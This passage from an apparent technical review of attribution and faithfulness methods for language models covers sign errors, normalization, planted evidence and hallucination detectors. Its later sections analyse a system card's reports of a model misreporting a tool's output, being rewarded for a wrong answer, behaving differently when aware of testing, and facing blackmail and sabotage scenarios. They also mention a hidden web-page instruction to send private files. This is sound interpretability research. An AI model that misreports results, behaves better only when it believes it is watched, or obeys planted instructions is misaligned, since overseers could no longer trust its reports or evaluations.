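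Their averages are still sensitive to differences in scale between datasets. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama, at 0.919, but scores on BoolQ, one of the five datasets, ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while no score on the other four exceeded 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method. The differences among the top methods are also small without BoolQ, so Grad-ELLM's first place depended largely on that dataset.

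### Checking the sign

None of these tests directly checks whether a score has the right sign. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a simple test for this. It takes the token with the largest absolute score, replaces it, and checks whether the prediction's probability moves in the direction the sign implies. A positive score is wrong if removing the token makes the model more confident. The results are averages over three ways of removing a token, and the table gives the share of wrong signs:

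| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The gradient here is the rate at which the prediction changes with the attention weight. Using only its size can't make any score negative but still reduces the errors, so the reduction must come from changing the top token. For a single row of weights, using only the gradient's sign corrects the signs of some scores but leaves the top token unchanged. The full gradient works best because it combines both improvements.

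Standard tests mostly missed sign errors. Liu and colleagues found similar sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores whether or not the top token had the wrong sign, probably because those tests remove many tokens at once. In two models that answer questions about images, attention weights and norm-based attribution had the wrong sign about 40% of the time but still did well on some tests.

Norm-based attribution measures only size and was never meant to distinguish support from opposition, so it is a little unfair to call this a failure of the method. But people reading a heat map often assume that the brightest word supports the answer, and the test shows how often they would be wrong. The test's main limitation is that it checks only one token per text and still depends on what replaces that token.

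Some recent tests still ignore signs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) orders tokens by absolute score, as Cunningham and Cirone do, and records the lowest likelihood reached so far at each step of its deletion test. Suppose the likelihood of the original answer goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.3, then 0.1 as the test deletes tokens. The test rescales 0.5 to 1 and 0.1 to 0. The rise to 0.7 disappears because the lowest value so far is still 0.5, so removing a token that opposed the answer looks the same as removing one that did nothing.

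### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a case where they know the right answer. Sarpong and Commey point out that planted evidence, unlike human annotations, reveals what a model relies on. Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in the training data of text classifiers, using three kinds of rules. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second one was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

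They inserted the tokens at random positions in extra training texts, which made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone would reliably predict the label. The planted rules lowered the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

A classifier's near-perfect accuracy on texts that follow the rule shows that it needs the planted tokens, but not how much it relies on each. When the label depends on the tokens' order, whichever token comes first is enough to determine the label. A model could rely mostly on that token, and an attribution method that correctly reported this might still score lower for ranking the other token too low. The rules are also much simpler than most of what a language model does.

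*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a similar idea to test methods that trace an answer to training documents. The researchers trained language models on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained the evidence. Averaging token scores over a whole document diluted the scores of the few tokens that mattered. Using only the top-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Repeated facts and misleading documents made the task harder for every method. The gain from using top tokens may be so large because an invented fact fits in a few words, and it might be smaller for broader claims whose evidence is spread over a page.

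An attribution method that does well on one kind of model may not do well on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested 13 attribution methods on eight image models and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. One common faithfulness measure barely distinguished the methods.

### When normalization decides a scientific result

In the August 2026 gaze study by Shankar and colleagues, nobody had tested which scores were faithful, and the conclusion depended on the normalization. All four of the study's CLIP models, which match images with captions, seemed to anticipate the cake with clipping, but only three did with shifting, two with softmax and none with raw scores. With raw scores, the estimates for three models were in the opposite direction from anticipation, though all four estimates were too noisy to interpret.

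Shankar and colleagues concluded that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task, partly because clipping worked best. But they judged the normalizations by whether each one produced the pattern seen in people, which was also the result they wanted to establish, so their comparison tests plausibility. A more direct check would be to cover the objects that have negative scores and see whether the match between picture and caption improves. If it did, those scores would contain real information that clipping discards.

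The order of clipping and summing could also matter. The main text describes clipping each image patch before adding up the patches in an object, while the appendix formula clips the object's total. An object with two patches that score 3 and −2 would get 3 under the first procedure and 1 under the second.

The researchers also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target a negative score as soon as the verb appeared. They regard this as an artifact, but it could also be a failed prediction. The two larger models showed the effect under all three rescalings, so the result isn't entirely fragile. The researchers also predicted that the effect would shrink once the caption named the cake. This decrease was significant in only one model with clipping, although it was significant when they pooled all four.

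### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness in a way that addresses the problem of strange inputs. An attribution is faithful for a given model, set of interventions and margin of error if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the margin of error.
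- **Validity:** the interventions are of a kind that the model encountered in training.

If the scores imply that masking a word will lower the answer's logit by 1.2, and masking it lowers the logit by 1.15, the attribution is off by 0.05. This test is valid only if the model was trained on inputs with masked words. Most removal tests on ordinary language models don't meet this condition, including those that set value vectors to zero.

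Madsen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, so that prompts with masked tokens would resemble its training inputs. During training, they replaced random tokens with a mask token and had the model restore them, masking anywhere from none of the text to all of it. For existing models, earlier work by Madsen and others added masking during fine-tuning.

This definition is more useful than asking that explanations reflect a model's reasoning, because researchers must name the change they want to predict. But agreement is easier to achieve for some interventions than for others. Steerling-8B's input scores are the measured effects of masking one token at a time, so they automatically agree with those effects. They may not predict the effect of masking several tokens together, since two words that support the same verdict can each look unimportant when masked alone.

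Masking can also bias the test when the masked input is valid. A model that has learned to restore missing words can often guess them from context, so masking a predictable word may change the output little even if the model relied on that word when it was present. The score then measures only what the word added beyond what the rest of the text implied, which is narrower than whether the model used the word.

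## What the measures can support in safety work

Safety analysts use attributions to support several kinds of claim, which need different evidence. They can show that an answer rests on a particular document with one convincing demonstration of influence, but showing that a loan model ignored an applicant's marital status requires ruling out every way it could have affected the output.

| Claim | Attention weights and vector lengths | Signed contributions and exact reconstructions | Evidence that would settle it |
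|---|---|---|---|
| The answer rests on a given source | Suggest where to look | Trace copied content, if attention weights stay fixed | The answer changes when the source changes |
| The model ignored an attribute or instruction | Can't establish it | Can't establish it | Many pairs of inputs that differ only in that respect, and even these only set a limit |
| A named internal feature produced a behavior | Can't identify the feature | Suggest a candidate | The behavior changes when researchers suppress that feature but not comparable ones |
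| A detector built on attention patterns works | Can serve as its input | Can serve as its input | Accuracy on new texts |

### Showing that an answer rests on a source

Suppose a model's summary contains an invented fact. An engineer computes attribution scores for the invented word over all the text before it and finds that most of the attribution falls on words the model has just written and little on the source document. Concluding from this that the document played no part is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show which earlier words helped predict the invented one, but the engineer wants to know which part of the document led to the error.

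In Nguyen's experiment with factual questions, the model's own earlier answer tokens received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start token. Excluding the formatting tokens raises the first three shares to 45%, 39% and 16%. Nguyen then held the answer tokens fixed and attributed each prediction to the prompt alone. This also changed the prompt tokens' ranking by attribution, which had a correlation of only 0.63 with the earlier ranking.

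Holding the earlier words fixed can hide part of the source document's influence. If the document led the model to write "the French president", and those words then led it to a wrong name, holding them fixed leaves out the document's indirect influence on the name. Methods that trace influence through generated tokens, such as CAGE, would include it.

The most direct check is to change the relevant passage and measure how much the probability of the original answer drops. A clear drop is good evidence that the answer depended on the passage. If the probability does not drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the fact may appear elsewhere in the document or the model may have learned it in training.

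### Why a claim of no influence is the hardest

A loan model might rely on an applicant's income if the file says "married" and on savings if it says "single". An early layer copies the marital status to the last position, where it affects only the query of a later head. For a married applicant, that head puts all its attention weight on the income, so marital status gets zero by attention weight, vector length and contribution weight. It could also get zero in an exact reconstruction of the whole model that freezes the attention weights, as long as the copied vector doesn't itself favor either decision. Yet if the income supports a score of 7 and the savings support a score of 3, changing "married" to "single" lowers the score from 7 to 3.

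A small score is weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute for other reasons too. In a file of 2,000 tokens, a token with a 1% share has 20 times what an even split would give it. Positive and negative contributions from different heads can cancel. Other details, such as a joint bank account, can reveal the same attribute. By the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the output can respond to the attribute even when a method like SHAP gives it a score of exactly zero. Developers can also train a model so that its attention weights hide its reliance on certain words.

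Testing pairs of files that differ only in marital status avoids most of these problems, but it can't prove that the effect is zero. If marital status changed 1% of decisions, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no change in 300 randomly chosen pairs. The result also applies only to files like the ones in the test. And if the joint account stays in both versions, the test measures only the effect of the word "married" and leaves out other details that reveal the applicant is married.

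Saying that an assistant "ignored" a suspicious instruction can mean that it didn't obey the instruction or that the instruction didn't affect its answer. If an assistant reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send someone private files, recognizes the trick and warns the user, the instruction has strongly influenced the answer even though the assistant didn't obey it. A high attribution score therefore doesn't prove obedience. A safety team usually needs to know whether the assistant followed the instruction, and can find out more reliably by comparing its actions with and without the instruction, in many wordings.

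### Detecting hallucinations from attention

A detector can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it is accurate on the texts it will be used on. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) tried to flag hallucinated tokens, which add baseless information or contradict the source. They used answers, summaries and business descriptions written by six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They then ran each prompt and response through a different model, Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and extracted its attention weights among the response tokens.

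For every head, they calculated how much attention each token received on average, how evenly that attention came from the tokens after it, and how evenly the token distributed its own attention. Llama has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gave 3,072 numbers per token. A small network learned from the annotated examples to turn these numbers into a verdict on each token. One version used raw attention weights, and the other used norm-based attribution. The table compares their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of the same language models fine-tuned to point out hallucinated passages directly:

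| Model and task | Raw attention weights | Norm-based attribution | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, question answering | 56.3 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama, business descriptions | 55.3 | 55.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama, summaries | 42.7 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen, question answering | 50.6 | 48.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen, business descriptions | 55.2 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen, summaries | 41.5 | 39.9 | 40.4 |

Neither version is better overall. On summaries, norm-based attribution scored 1.8 points higher than raw attribution with Llama and 1.6 points lower with Qwen. The two versions can also make different errors even when their F1 scores are similar. On question answering with Llama, the raw version caught 69% of the hallucinated tokens, but only 48% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. The norm-based version caught 54%, and 57% of its flags were correct. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing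 hallucinations might therefore prefer raw weights for this task.

Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't explain why a model hallucinated, because the attention weights come from a model that read the text, not the one that wrote it. The weights also exclude attention to the source document, so they can't directly show whether a statement is based on it. The detector presumably works because the reading model also processes the document, and its attention within the response changes when something in the response doesn't fit the document.

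One of Ogasa and Arase's features, meant to measure how evenly a token receives attention, would be a poor explanation because of its formula. They multiply each row by its length to correct for position, but the printed formula then divides each row by its total, which cancels the correction. The values in a column also don't sum to one, so the formula doesn't give a true entropy. The resulting number can still be useful to a trained classifier.

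The more important limitation is that the training and test texts came from the same six models, so the scores don't measure how well the detector would work on a newer model. Hallucinations were also rare, at 3% to 5% of the test tokens. A competing method, Lookback Lens, uses the share of attention that goes to the source instead of the response. It scored no higher than 20.5 on any task because it labeled almost every token as correct. Its low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of training a classifier on rare events, so they provide little evidence about whether the share contains useful information.

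### Attribution graphs in audits

Attribution graphs, which trace an output back through a model's internal features, have started to appear in safety audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an episode in which a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to mislead the user.

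The graph showed two competing routes. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result and supported 492. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active in the user's question and supported 491. Anthropic concluded that the model had computed the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that its attention to this earlier result, rather than an intention to deceive, produced the false report.

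The researchers also found deception features at the tokens after "491". An activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe internal activity in words, described the assistant as about to give a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model recognized the discrepancy after writing the answer.

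The graph makes the first conclusion plausible, but Anthropic reports no experiment that suppressed either number feature to see whether the answer changed. The conclusion also includes the claim that deception didn't help produce the false report. The timing partly supports this, since activity at later tokens can't have caused an earlier token. But it doesn't rule out weaker activity before the answer, or a cause missing from the graph.

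A second case has better support. During training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. The researchers used a graph to trace the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement. They also knew that training had mistakenly rewarded 48, so they had reason to expect such a feature even without the graph. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the model settled on 24 would have been a stronger test, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

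Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic did intervene, but on directions in the model's internal vectors rather than on the graphs. The researchers inhibited several directions associated with being in a test. When they inhibited one that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions. Random directions had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the test-related direction, or something closely tied to it, affects behavior.

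In scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehavior stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers inhibited. This is weaker evidence that awareness of being tested made no difference, because in the blackmail scenario the activation oracle still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness after the intervention. The model may have continued to behave well because it recognized the test. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview also covers experiments that inhibit representations of this awareness.

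The supporting evidence isn't fully independent either. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic report, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the activation oracle, which began as an early version of Opus 4.6.

Madsen and colleagues propose designing models so that explanations and interventions use the same parts. Their Steerling-8B passes information through a layer of labeled concepts just before it scores possible next words. Each word's score is an exact sum that includes each concept's contribution, and an auditor can suppress a concept by editing its direction. This makes it much easier to test whether a concept affected an answer. However, the sum doesn't show why the concept was active, and it includes an unlabeled part where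 an unnamed cause could remain.

### What an attribution report has to state

Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with an "attribution contract" that specifies five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit. These choices can substantially change the results. In the experiment with factual questions, holding the answer tokens fixed had this effect.

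Sarpong and Commey propose a longer checklist, with ten items in three groups:

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and its output score; the features and any change to the scores' signs or scale; the baseline |
| Method | What it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties the method satisfies; the approximation error |
| Evidence | Sanity checks; tests of faithfulness and stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

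The baseline should be listed separately because changing it can reverse a score's sign. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching the baseline from zero to an average input reversed the signs Integrated Gradients gave to most features. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports, on a credit-risk model, specifies 1,000 reference records as the baseline. It also warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the method may understate their joint effect.

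How closely the scores add up to the correct total can depend on what is held fixed. The model that Nguyen used for the factual questions has a router that sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, and its choices can change along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. With 200 steps, the scores missed the correct total by a median of 47% when the router chose again at each step, and by 17% when Nguyen fixed its choices. In a deletion test, the rankings still beat random ones for 91% of the explained tokens, and their performance was only weakly related to the size of the error. A report should state such an error, but the ranking may still be useful.

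Neither proposal fully covers attribution matrices. One item on the checklist is whether the scores were "normalized", which could mean dividing by the total of a row, a head or a layer, before or after clipping. Another is a general measure of faithfulness, but a method can do well on average and still be wrong about the claim in question. A report should therefore also state which total was used, the order of the steps, and an intervention that could disprove the particular claim.

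### One claim with its choices stated

In the episode with the faulty tool, for example, the claim in such a report would be that the model reported 491 because it relied more on the program described in the question than on the tool's result.

| Choice | What the report could state |
|---|---|
| Target | The log-probability of "491" minus that of "492", at the point where the model reports the tool's result |
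| Features | The program description, the tool's result, and the rest of the prompt as one group |
| Held fixed | The words the model has already written in its reply |
| Baseline | The same conversation with a different program, whose correct answer and tool result are both 305 |
| Sign rule | Keep signs, so that positive scores favor 491 |
| Total | The change in the target between the two conversations, with any unexplained remainder listed |
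| Confirming intervention | Change the program and the tool's result separately |

Suppose the target is 0 in the baseline, and the scores are 5 for the program, −3 for the tool's result and 0.5 for the rest. They add up to 2.5, which makes the model about 12 times as likely to write 491 as 492. Other sign rules would give a different impression:

| Rule | Program | Tool's result | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
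| Keep signs | 5 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Take absolute values, then set the total to one | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Clip negatives, then set the total to one | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |

The program ranks first under every normalization rule, so the main claim doesn't depend on which one is used. But clipping removes the competition between the two routes, and taking absolute values makes the tool's result seem to support 491.

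To test the claim, the researchers could change the tool's result from 492 to 497 and leave the program alone. The model should still report 491. They could then restore the tool's result and change the program so that its correct answer is 486. The model should then report 486. If it reported the tool's number instead, the claim would be wrong. Repeating this with many problems would show whether the first one was typical.

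These changes wouldn't show whether the model had computed 491 while reading the question, as Anthropic concluded, or worked it out again when it replied. To test that, the researchers would have to suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 at the question and, for comparison, suppress other features that were equally active there. If the answer shifted toward 492 only when they suppressed the 91 feature, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's explanation.
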